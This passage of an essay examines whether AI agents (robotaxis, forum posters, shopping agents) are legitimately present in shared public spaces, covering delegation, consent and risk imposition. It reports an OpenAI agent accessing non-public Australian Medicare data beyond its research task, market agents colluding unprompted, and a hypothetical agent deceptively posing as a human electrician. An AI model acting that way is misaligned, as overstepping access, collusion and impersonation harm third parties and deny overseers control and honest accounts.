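# Legitimacy and Consent When AI Agents Enter Shared Public Spaces

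## How AI agents enter roads, forums and markets

AI agents are systems that use artificial intelligence to choose and carry out actions with little step-by-step human direction. An agent may be software, a vehicle or a robot. As of late 2026, agents carry passengers on public roads, write posts and edits in online communities, and buy, sell and set prices in markets. People were using these spaces before the agents came, and many now bear part of the risk of an arrangement they never chose. The question of legitimacy is whether the agents are there rightfully, and it can remain open even when their presence is lawful, useful or popular.

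AI agents enter shared public spaces in ordinary situations. A robotaxi turns across a crossing just after a pedestrian has left it. An agent answers a wiring question on a volunteer-run home-repair forum, using an account that looks like any other. A shopping agent competes with a woman for the last two tickets to a concert and reloads the page faster than she can.

In each case, the *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The *operator* is the company or person that deploys the agent and can stop it, and may also be the principal. A *third party* is anyone the agent affects who is not its principal, operator or customer.

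| | Robotaxi | Forum agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The robotaxi company | The user who sent it | The user who wants the tickets |
| Operator | The same company | An AI company, or the user who runs the software at home | An AI company, such as Meta for its agent Muse or OpenAI for Dots |
| Third parties | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road workers | Readers, other members, moderators | The rival buyer, the ticket seller |
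| Who gains | The passenger and the company | The user, who gets an audience or a reputation | The user, and the company that sells the agent |
| Who bears the risk | Everyone on the street, including the passenger | Anyone who follows bad advice, and the moderators who must catch it | The rival buyer, and the seller if the order goes wrong |

In the robotaxi column, the principal is the company, because it decides how the car drives, where it waits and when it stays off the road. One could call the passenger the principal for naming the destination, but the passenger's relationship to the company is much like any taxi customer's.

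"Little direction" can also include some human help. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote staff who help cars in difficulty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that they did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every hundred rides.

Older automation lies at the other edge of the definition. A scraper, a program that copies data from web pages, runs one fixed routine. An agent asked to find a restaurant may use a scraper to collect reviews, but it then weighs the options and chooses one. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues stress this difference in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between agents and the trading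 programs on stock exchanges. Those programs execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so any pattern in the trading traces back to the firms that designed them. Pricing software can be of either kind, and a shopper can't easily tell which kind set the price.

Pattison and colleagues describe web access as a matter among three parties: a user who delegates authority, an agent that exercises it, and a platform that admits or blocks the agent. They write from the standpoint of consumers who stand to benefit, and their model is adequate for a dispute between a shopper and a shop. But it leaves out rival buyers and moderators, whose interests count only if the platform decides to protect them. Websites also cannot always tell whom they are dealing with. According to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), agents now act for millions of people, but the servers they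 visit can detect only the intermediary, not the user. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells security and delivery services to websites. The problem is still real, since a forum member with a grievance against an agent may have no idea who sent it.

### What kind of spaces these are

Economists classify resources by two properties. A resource is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if keeping people out is practical. A sandwich has both properties and a lighthouse beam has neither. A film behind a paywall is excludable but not rivalrous, since one more viewer takes nothing from the others. A fishery is a *common-pool resource*, meaning that it is rivalrous but hard to keep people out of.

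Both properties come in degrees, and technology changes them. A traffic lane is hardly rivalrous at three in the morning but highly rivalrous at half past eight. Site owners long kept machines out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, and with checks for signs such as inhuman request rates. Pattison and colleagues describe how agents that work through a user's own logged-in browser have weakened those checks. Site owners now find it harder to exclude machines from pages that are open to people.

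American courts have sometimes made the owner's remedy depend on something close to rivalry, where one party's use leaves less for others. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped an auction aggregator from crawling eBay's site, where its crawler made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused Intel a remedy against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because the messages had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. A test of this kind protects computer systems but would not help a volunteer who spent an evening checking an agent's posts.

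Rivalry and excludability describe a resource. Who governs it is a separate matter, and four arrangements are easy to confuse:

- A *commons* is a resource or space that many users share and govern by rules they hold in common.
- *Open access* is the condition of a resource that anyone may use and no one governs.
- *Public property* belongs to a state or city, which makes the rules on the public's behalf.
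- A *private platform open to the public* belongs to a company or person who invites everyone in, on terms the owner can change.

A road is public property. Its users do not own it, and a state agency can remove one of them, as California's did when [it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026](#). But a street physically resembles a common-pool resource, because most streets have no gate and every car takes up room. Drivers and pedestrians also maintain some rules among themselves, such as a wave to mean "go ahead", and to that extent they manage the road as a commons.

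Space and safety are limited on a road. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's stated reason for the ban was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The cars also take up road space when they are empty. They drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and had no rider for 47.9% of those miles (about 16 million), up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests several causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars moving into new territory, but says the data are not enough to tell which were responsible. Over the same three months, Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. The state counts any contact, however slight, so the figure is a poor guide to injuries.

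The forum comes closest to a commons in the strict sense. Members write the posting rules, and moderators drawn from the membership enforce them. But the discussions often sit on the servers of a company that can redesign the software, overrule the moderators or close the site. The text is not scarce, because reading an answer does not use it up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) takes from Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom the point that shared knowledge still depends on rivalrous work. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but someone must do the work of curating it and keeping track of its sources. In the wiring example, that work takes a moderator's attention. Trust is scarce too, since readers who suspect that many answers come from machines will start to doubt the careful human ones.

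"Market" is the least precise of the three words. Stalls on a town square stand on public property, while an online shop may belong to a single seller who sets all the terms. That seller can accept a customer but refuse the customer's agent. Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard forming in the preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over a shopping agent. The standard would require permission from both the user and the platform.

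Tickets are scarce, but buyers also depend on fair prices and orderly trading, which no single purchase uses up but misconduct can spoil for everyone. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointment slots or bidding opportunities, and they suggest caps or priority queues as a remedy. They also cite experiments in which agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market without being told to.

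The word "commons" therefore describes some things inside these spaces better than the spaces themselves. The state owns the lane and a company owns the server, but nobody owns the moderators' patience or the general expectation that a car will stop for a pedestrian, and everyone who uses the space draws on them.

### Hardin's pasture

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about shared resources, which is that people will ruin them. His example was a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole benefit, but all the herders share the damage to the grass.

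Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and one more cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 30 worth of damage, which the ten share equally. The owner gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7, while the group as a whole loses 20. This is true for each herder whatever the others do, so each adds a cow, and each then gains 10 and loses 30. In general, if a cow brings its owner a benefit *b* and does total damage *d* shared among *n* herders, adding it benefits the owner and harms the group whenever *d*/*n* < *b* < *d*. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and many readers inferred that only private ownership or outside control could prevent it.

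Garrido-Merchán summarises the reply to Hardin, which is that he had described open access, with no limits on who may graze animals on the pasture or how much. Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for her work on the commons, studied real irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, forests and alpine pastures. She found bounded communities that made and enforced their own rules, in some cases for centuries, and listed principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Her evidence refutes the claim that sharing must end in ruin, though some of the groups she studied failed to govern themselves.

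Hardin's account of overuse applies to AI agents, which make it much easier for one person to add to the load on a shared space. Someone who once had an hour to write two forum answers can send an agent to write two hundred, and checking them still takes human time. But Hardin's herders all own cattle, so they all impose the same burden on one another and have a reason to agree on a limit. A pedestrian has no robotaxis and nothing to withhold from a robotaxi company, which loses little when she waits longer to cross. Self-government is harder to start when the people who add the burden are not the ones who bear it.

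### How many agents there are

Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week. That figure is almost certainly out of date, since California alone reached about 357,000 a week in September. Growth has been uneven, and California's third-quarter total was 3% below its second-quarter total.

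Waymo's robotaxi service area is still growing. On 14 October the company opened its service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Residents of these areas become third parties to the service without taking any action.

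Machines now make more web requests than people do. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated visitors account for more than half of the traffic to the sites the company serves, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 as 57.5% of webpage requests. The French security group Thales puts the automated share at 53% for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to count automated traffic.

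Most of the automated traffic in these percentages does not come from agents. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. But these agents produced only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to the account of the same research in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Nearly all the rest came from crawlers that gather training data and scrapers that fetch pages for immediate use. The true share of agents may be higher, because filters can miss a browser agent that moves and clicks like a person.

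Agents' share of market activity is still small. The research firm PitchBook estimated in July 2026 that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them, Osmonbekov reported. PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang attributed this limit to payments and liability, which remain unsettled for agents. If he is right, the number of agents that buy and sell could rise quickly once those issues are settled, and marketplaces would need to have their rules ready before then.

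The pedestrian, the moderator and the woman who lost the tickets cannot tell from these numbers whether the agent had a right to be there. An agent's entry might be legitimate because the owner of the space allows it, because its user has a right to be there, or only if its operator also meets some duty to everyone else. It is also unclear whose consent the agent needs, since the pedestrian has signed nothing and the forum's members joined before there were agents to object to. Someone also has to write the rules. That could be a city or national government for roads, the moderators or the hosting company for forums, and the seller or a regulator for markets.

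## What legitimacy means, and whether an agent inherits its user's right of access

Arguments about AI agents often confuse four claims: that an agent's presence is lawful, that it does more good than harm, that people accept it, and that it is legitimate. Any of these can be true while another is false. A robotaxi company may hold a valid permit, its cars may crash less often than human drivers, and most residents may like them, but a pedestrian could still ask what gives the company the right to send its cars down her street. *Legitimacy* here covers both a rule-maker's authority and an entrant's presence.

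| Claim | What would establish it | A case where it holds and another claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is legally permitted | Statutes, permits, terms of service | No rule limits agents on a small forum, so a company sends three hundred. Their answers are poor and the moderators resign. The agents are lawful but harmful. |
| Its presence does more good than harm | Evidence of its effects, compared with what would happen without it | An agent corrects thousands of spelling mistakes on a volunteer encyclopedia that requires approval for bots, and nobody has approved it. It is useful but not permitted. |
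| People accept it | Surveys, complaints, how people behave around it | Forum members grow fond of a retired electrician who is really an agent. They accept it only because it has deceived them, so its presence is not legitimate. |
| Its presence is legitimate | A moral argument about how the agent stands to the people it affects | After a fair debate, members vote to admit a clearly labelled agent for six months. Its answers turn out to be useless. It is there rightfully but does no good. |

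Legality is the easiest of these to check, but it can change overnight. California's freeway ban changed it for Waymo, although the cars were as safe as they had been the day before.

Good results are harder to separate from legitimacy. The philosopher A. John Simmons drew the distinction for states in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). Justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to rule particular people, which includes imposing duties on them and enforcing those duties. Simmons, following John Locke, argues that this right comes only from the state's actual dealings with each person, above all from that person's free consent. A state could therefore be legitimate towards one resident but not towards her neighbour.

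Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm can be efficient and generous, and treat every client well, without gaining a right to have you as a client. Similarly, evidence that robotaxis prevent injuries would be a strong reason to allow them and would rebut the objection that they are dangerous, but it would not by itself oblige a pedestrian to make room for them.

The comparison has limits, because a robotaxi company does not claim to govern anyone. Simmons mentions a weaker notion of legitimacy as a mere liberty, where the holder does no wrong by acting but nobody else owes it anything. *Standing*, a recognised claim to be present and to act in a space, is stronger. A moderator may delete an agent's forum answers without giving a reason if the agent has only a liberty to post, but owes the user a reason if the agent has standing through that user.

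Simmons's test may also be too strict for roads. If driving down a street required the consent of everyone who walks there, human drivers would fail too. Immanuel Kant argued instead that people's rights are secure only under common laws, so everyone has a duty to live under them, and the reasons for having a state are also reasons to obey it. Simmons objects that a duty to live under some state does not explain why anyone must obey a particular one. But Kant's argument is fairly persuasive about traffic, where people cannot avoid one another and need a single set of rules. It is much weaker for a forum, which anyone can avoid.

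### Acceptance and the "social licence"

Businesses call public acceptance a *social licence to operate*, which Vanclay (2026) explains in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* as the approval that a project has from local communities and others it affects. Vanclay shows that Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, used the phrase in August 1996 to describe the trust that banks had built and were at risk of losing. Writers often credit it instead to Jim Cooney, who in 1997 was managing risk for mining and other extraction companies. According to *The Social Licence to Operate*, Cooney had noticed that local communities could disrupt a mine or make it very expensive to run, even when it complied with the law and had the government's support.

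The term came from business, which helps explain its main weakness. A company can treat approval as a risk to manage and attend only to people who could cause it trouble. One of Vanclay's examples is the pollution of the Ok Tedi river system in Papua New Guinea. In 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, said a company needed a social licence, by which he meant broad community consent. He then admitted that BHP had not paid enough attention to the group living where the sediment was worst. Similarly, counts of robotaxi rides measure acceptance among passengers but not among the cyclists who share the road with them.

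Social scientists often define legitimacy as acceptance. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can, as the encyclopedia entry *Political Legitimacy* explains. Simmons objects that this definition makes legitimacy a claim about subjects' feelings, when it should be a claim about the state, and that it would let a government become more legitimate by indoctrinating people. The agent posing as an electrician would likewise gain legitimacy by deceiving people.

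*Legitimacy as Affirmation* defends the middle position that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its power over them, even if they never formally consented. Something similar seems right for agents, provided people know what they are affirming. If a forum's members have happily accepted a labelled agent for a year, their acceptance counts somewhat in favour of its legitimacy, but it would not if they had been deceived about what the agent was.

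### The entrant and the body that admits it

An agent that enters a space needs a right to be there, and the body that admits it needs the further right to make rules that other people should respect. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) examines this further right in organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). It separates *normative* legitimacy, which is having the right to rule, from *sociological* legitimacy, which is being widely believed to have it. People who argue about whether the WTO is legitimate are usually arguing about normative legitimacy.

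A legitimate body gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on liking each rule, which Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason. A cyclist may think her state was foolish to license a robotaxi company and still have reason to respect the licence while she campaigns against it. But if the company that hosts a forum admits agents over the moderators' objections, members may doubt that the company had the right to decide, even if the agents are excellent.

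Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that lawful creation is enough. On that view, a global institution is legitimate because states agreed to set it up. Many of those states abuse their own citizens, however, and have no legitimacy to pass on. Weak states also have little real choice about joining the WTO, since staying out would cost them so much. In place of legality the two authors propose three criteria:

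- *Minimal moral acceptability*: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- *Institutional integrity*: its conduct does not depart flagrantly from its own procedures and goals.

Each criterion is a matter of degree and they count together, so a body can fall short on one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are worse. A road agency would do badly on integrity if it promised to suspend operators after serious crashes and never did, and badly on comparative benefit if a neighbouring state had a much better system that it could cheaply copy.

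Outsiders need information to judge an institution's legitimacy, and it is not enough for the institution to be accountable to someone. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A hosting company might likewise answer promptly to its advertisers and ignore its moderators. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge whom an institution answers to, and they presume it illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need. Their standard was written for institutions that have no world electorate, so residents of a city, which does have voters, can reasonably expect more than it requires.

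### The argument from delegation

Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent can have standing before any owner admits it, because its user already has standing. Their argument has five steps:

1. The user is entitled to read a page or use a service.
2. People may ordinarily exercise their entitlements through authorised delegates.
3. A delegate claims nothing of its own, since it is only the means by which the user exercises her entitlement.
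4. Blocking the agent therefore amounts to blocking the user.
5. Anyone with power over other people's lawful conduct needs a good reason to restrict it.

There is therefore a strong presumption against blocking a user's authorised agent. Pattison and colleagues support this argument by comparing the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot speak for herself. A hospital that ignored the surrogate would be ignoring the patient.

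Pattison and colleagues compare an AI agent to a browser. They think websites should be neutral about agents, just as they should not make access depend on which browser you choose. Platforms often forbid customers to share an account with a friend, but Pattison and colleagues distinguish this from using an agent, because the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent would never have been a customer.

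This is a moral argument, and American law does not support it. Site owners have wide discretion to block automated visitors, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court affirmed that companies have no general duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge this and want legislators to change the law.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different limits. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent should inherit its user's presumption of access, "no more, no less", with separate rules for commercial training and for agents that gather content for many users. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a narrower right to let a machine use one's own account. The user must be able to revoke it, and she remains the contracting party. The right adds nothing to what the account already allows, and it does not let her agent bypass security or demand a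 special technical connection.

#### Three principles

Pattison and colleagues draw three principles from their argument. One of them, the *delegation principle*, is that a person entitled to use a service may ordinarily use it through an authorised agent.

*Transparency* applies to both platforms and agents. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit or block and why, because a user whose purchase keeps failing cannot otherwise tell whether her agent is working badly or the shop is sabotaging it. Agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them.

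*Proportional restriction* means that a platform may restrict agents only to address concrete risks. Evidence of these risks can come from real incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. A restriction must also pass three tests, which Pattison and colleagues borrow from constitutional law: it must be suited to its aim, be the mildest measure that achieves that aim, and not do more harm than good.

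Suppose agents on the wiring forum have given dangerous advice, and the moderators ban all agents. The ban suits its aim because it removes the source of the advice. But it probably fails the second test, because banning agents only from *answering* questions would protect readers equally well and still let members' agents search old threads. Even the narrower ban could fail the third test if the advice had done little harm and some disabled members depended on agents to write their posts.

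Acceptable reasons for a restriction include server costs, fraud, safety and the privacy of third parties, but not locking in customers' data or shielding a business from competition. Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting advertising revenue is also unacceptable, since people can already use ad blockers.

They make an exception for spaces meant for humans, such as support groups, where a large number of agents could defeat the purpose. Even there, they want agents excluded only rarely and for a concrete reason.

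That seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Platforms owe their users reasons because they have power over those users, and a marketplace that millions of people depend on has a great deal. A bereavement group with six volunteer moderators has almost none, and a member who isn't allowed to send her agent can still come herself. Clubs commonly choose their members without first proving that the people they exclude would do harm. The exception would probably protect the bereavement group, but its volunteers would first have to make their case, and they have little time to do so.

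### Where the premises weaken

Some entitlements cannot be passed on. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, generally lets you appoint someone to do whatever you may do yourself, unless the law or an agreement requires you to act in person. For example, you can send a friend to collect a parcel but not to sit your exam. You cannot lend a driving licence either, because it certifies the holder's skill. A robotaxi therefore has to qualify by itself, even if its passenger has a licence. For this reason, arguments based on delegation have little bearing on driverless cars and apply most naturally online.

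#### One right, thousands of agents

A right that is harmless at human speed may cause harm when agents use it. Suppose a forum of 500 people receives 40 posts a day, and its moderators can read them all. The rules let members post as often as they like, which is manageable because typing is slow. If fifty members each set an agent to post twenty times a day, the moderators have a thousand more posts to read, although nobody has broken a rule.

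Agents can also burden platforms by reading them. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent working on a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. They reply that proportional restriction already covers such cases. They oppose indiscriminate exclusion, but they do not claim that agents have a right to take part however they like, and they accept Wikipedia's ban on an agent called TomWikiAssist.

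Giving each member and her agent a single shared allowance would fit the idea that an agent inherits no more than its user had, but it would solve only part of the problem, because most people seldom use the rights they have. If all 500 members had agents that posted once a day, nobody would exceed what an active human does, yet the forum would receive more than twelve times its usual number of posts. The forum might then have to lower the limit for everyone, which would leave people who never used an agent with less freedom than before.

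#### Browser or guest

The comparison with browsers is strongest when an agent is reading pages. Screen readers and ad blockers also process a page on a person's behalf, and they change only what that person perceives. An agent that compares the prices of ten kettles does much the same for its user.

Posting, bargaining and bidding are different because other people have to respond. An agent that does these things resembles a guest sent in someone else's place. If you invite a colleague to dinner and she sends her assistant, you could fairly object that you had invited her, even though he may be acting entirely on her behalf. You could object even if he owed you nothing for the meal. Members of a support group could object to an agent for a similar reason, because they come to talk to people who have been through the same thing.

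The browser comparison also fits awkwardly with Pattison and colleagues' case for new rules, which relies on agents having judgment that scrapers lack. They could fairly answer that judgment is irrelevant, since a lawyer also exercises judgment and still claims no rights of her own. But that answer makes the agent a representative rather than a tool, and people are generally free to decide which representatives they will deal with.

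The software has no interests of its own, but the company that supplies it may benefit by earning a subscription fee or gathering useful data. Because collecting training data during a user's errand goes beyond what the user authorised, Pattison and colleagues would forbid it, but the company could still earn its fee.

#### Whom the user's authority binds

When a user authorises an agent, she changes her own legal position. If her agent orders a drill, she owes the shop the money. Agency law calls the power she gave the agent *actual authority*. It also protects third parties through *apparent authority*, which exists when her own words or conduct lead the shop to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her. If she tells a shop that her agent handles all her orders, she may have to pay for a drill she had privately told the agent not to buy.

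None of this obliges the shop to deal with the agent at all, let alone a bystander to put up with it. A medical surrogate can refuse a drug for the patient she represents, but not for the patient in the next bed. Likewise, a user can delegate her own right to enter a forum, but not authority over the moderators' time, which she never had. The argument from delegation therefore gives an agent some standing against an owner who would shut out its user, but showing that the people inside should accept the agent takes a separate argument.

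In reply to owners who insist on their property rights, Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms often present themselves as open and neutral venues, partly to avoid liability for what users do there. Having claimed neutrality, they argue, platforms should not dictate how users gain access. This is a good reply to a giant platform that does claim neutrality, but a small forum that describes itself as a place for people to talk to one another has made no such claim.

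### Agents that go beyond their mandate

An agent can inherit only what its user was entitled to do, so delegation does not justify anything beyond that. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending, and that it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

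Here OpenAI was both principal and operator, because the breach took place during its own training and evaluation. The task was innocent, and anyone may read published health statistics. But no human researcher was entitled to anything else the agent accessed, so the agent had no right of access to inherit. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access was unauthorised, and apologised.

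Agency law has rules for human agents who overstep. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer never ordered the act. A person who claims an authority he doesn't have may have to compensate anyone who relied on it. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so this second rule works only if the law makes a company or user pay in its place.

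A third party also needs to know that something has happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It used an address meant for tips from the public. The government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office, according to Information Age. Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) that the wait infuriated Australian officials.

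The law generally treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal. If the same rule applied to software, OpenAI would have counted as knowing in June. There is a good case for applying it, because without it companies would have less reason to check what their agents were doing.

Pattison and colleagues respond to fears about dangerous agents by saying that they defend only authenticated agents that stay within their mandate and are loyal to their users. They acknowledge that building such agents isn't easy. But a website must decide whether to admit an agent before it can see how the agent will behave. Proportional restriction lets a site rely on evidence about a whole class of agents, but the decision then depends heavily on how broadly one defines the class. The Medicare breach might count against unreleased models in training, against every agent OpenAI makes, or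 against any agent capable enough to do the same.

### Licence plates for agents

Websites could judge agents more precisely if they knew which agent was visiting and for whom. An *agent identifier* is a credential that links an agent to the person or company responsible for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its registered owner. Pattison and colleagues think existing technology could support such identifiers. OAuth 2.0, for example, is a widely used standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. Verifiable credentials, another standard, are digitally signed statements that a website can check.

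One objection to making agents identify their users is privacy, since people can read much of the web without giving a name. Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent there should prove only that *someone* has authorised it. Number plates work similarly, since passers-by can note the number but cannot look up the owner. *Towards an Agent-First Web* would have agents declare whom they represent, at what scale and for what purpose, without proving their full identity. This is simpler and more private, but a dishonest scraper could make the same declaration.

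Reliable identifiers would solve some practical problems. A forum could treat one person's fifty agents as one member with one allowance. A site could refuse unidentified scrapers without turning away people's shopping agents, and block an agent whose user had withdrawn permission. People would also know where to send complaints.

But a license plate doesn't show that the driver is sober or that the car is allowed on a footpath. Similarly, an agent with a valid credential can still exceed its instructions, and one that is breaking into a system is unlikely to present its credential. Plates also depend on a registry, police who can consult it, and penalties for driving without a plate. The web has no single equivalent of any of these, and an agent can easily visit a site in another country. Even if the web had all three, a moderator who traced an agent to its user would know whom to complain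 to but would still have to decide whether the agent should be there.

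## Imposing risk on people who did not choose it

A robotaxi turned across a crossing but did not touch the pedestrian, who had already stepped onto the pavement. Its operator still exposed her to a chance of harm, which is *risk imposition* whether or not the harm occurs. If she complained, replying that nothing had happened to her would not address that risk.

Extreme cases show that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a rule that lets anyone load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aim it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay for any injury. He thinks this would clearly be wrong even with full payment. One stranger in six would not be shot, but it would be odd to tell him he had nothing to complain about.

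Philosophers disagree about what his complaint is. Fear cannot fully explain it, because people often never learn of the risks that others expose them to. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) compares several other explanations. Claire Finkelstein holds that being at risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. Stephen Perry disagrees. If a toxin at work makes a quarter of the exposed men ill, each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin act or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group and is not a further fact about any particular man, who will either fall ill or stay well. Perry still thinks that exposing the men can infringe their rights, because people with a strong interest in staying unharmed also have an interest in keeping that interest secure.

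Perry's account explains how the pedestrian can have a complaint without an injury. It leaves open how much risk is too much.

### The paralysis problem

A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid almost everything, because almost every activity puts somebody at some risk. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. If the pedestrian had such a right, everyone else would have the same right against her. She would not be allowed to cycle to work, because she might hit someone, or fry an egg in a block of flats, because she might start a fire.

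Dropping the right altogether would solve the problem, but the stranger would then have no complaint about the gun. Steigleder therefore proposes two rights that limit each other. Each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. The difficulty is in saying which reasons are sufficient.

A hypothetical city helps to compare the answers. It has a million residents, who all walk about equally; 800,000 also ride in cars, and 200,000 never do. Its cars cover 10 billion miles a year. Human drivers kill 0.9 occupants and 0.3 pedestrians per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet that took over all the driving would kill 0.2 occupants and 0.4 pedestrians over the same distance.

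| | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Robotaxis that are also safer for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants killed per 100 million miles | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrians killed per 100 million miles | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Deaths in the city per year | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Yearly risk of death for a resident who rides | 142.5 in a million | 65 in a million | 45 in a million |
| Yearly risk of death for a resident who never rides | 30 in a million | 40 in a million | 20 in a million |

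With the first fleet, total deaths halve, but ten more pedestrians die each year and the risk to a resident who never rides goes up by a third.

### Adding up the benefits

The simplest answer is to allow a risk whenever its total expected benefits across everyone exceed its total expected harms. Frying an egg easily passes this test, and the robotaxi fleet also passes because it saves 70 occupants a year while killing 10 pedestrians.

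However, a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. If all 60 remaining deaths fell on the 200,000 people who never ride, their yearly risk would be 300 in a million, ten times what it was, but the total would still be 60.

A defender can reply that if someone did not know which resident she would be, she would still choose the city with 60 deaths over the city with 120. That is a good reason to care about total deaths. But the woman who never gets into a car knows which resident she is, and the only reason this reply gives her to accept the change is that other people gain.

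### Compensation and thresholds

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated a person's rights as a boundary that others may sometimes cross if they pay *full compensation*, meaning enough to leave her no worse off than if they had not crossed it. He thought some crossings should be forbidden even with compensation, because if people could break one another's arms and pay afterwards, everyone would live in fear, including those who were never injured and so never paid. A community may therefore prohibit acts that are dangerous enough, but it must compensate the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, it may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive if it makes up for what he loses, perhaps by paying for taxis.

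In the invented city, Nozick's approach leaves two options. The company may run its fleet and compensate the people it harms, or the city may ban the fleet and compensate those who lose out, presumably the passengers who must keep travelling at a higher risk.

Nobody can compensate the dead, but the company could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. If residents who never ride would each accept $100 a year to bear an extra ten-in-a-million risk of death, the company could pay all 200,000 of them for $20 million a year, or only a fifth of a cent per mile. But residents who had no chance to refuse the payment have not agreed to the risk, and some of them might have wanted far more than $100.

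Compensation works best where the loss is money. If a shopping agent places a mistaken order, its operator can repay the seller in full. No one can fully compensate a reader who electrocutes himself by following a forum agent's wiring advice.

Another way to avoid paralysis is to recognise a right only against risks above a *threshold*. Traffic law does something like this by allowing drivers only a little alcohol in their blood. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that the paralysis problem seems fatal for a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. Its placement matters greatly in the invented city, where a limit of 35 deaths in a million for people on foot would allow human drivers and forbid the robotaxis, although twice as many people would die as a result. A limit of 50 would allow both.

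Whether a risk exceeds the threshold also depends on whose risks are added together. If each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet needs 200,000 cars. Each car then has a one in 5,000 chance of killing a pedestrian in a given year, and each resident has a two in ten billion chance of being killed by that particular car. That risk falls below any sensible threshold, yet the fleet kills 40 pedestrians a year. A threshold theorist can reply that one company controls all the cars, so its whole fleet should count as one source of risk. This seems reasonable, because the company can change how every car drives with one software update. But it implies that 200,000 private owners could impose the same total risk without infringing anyone's rights.

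### A fair exchange of risks

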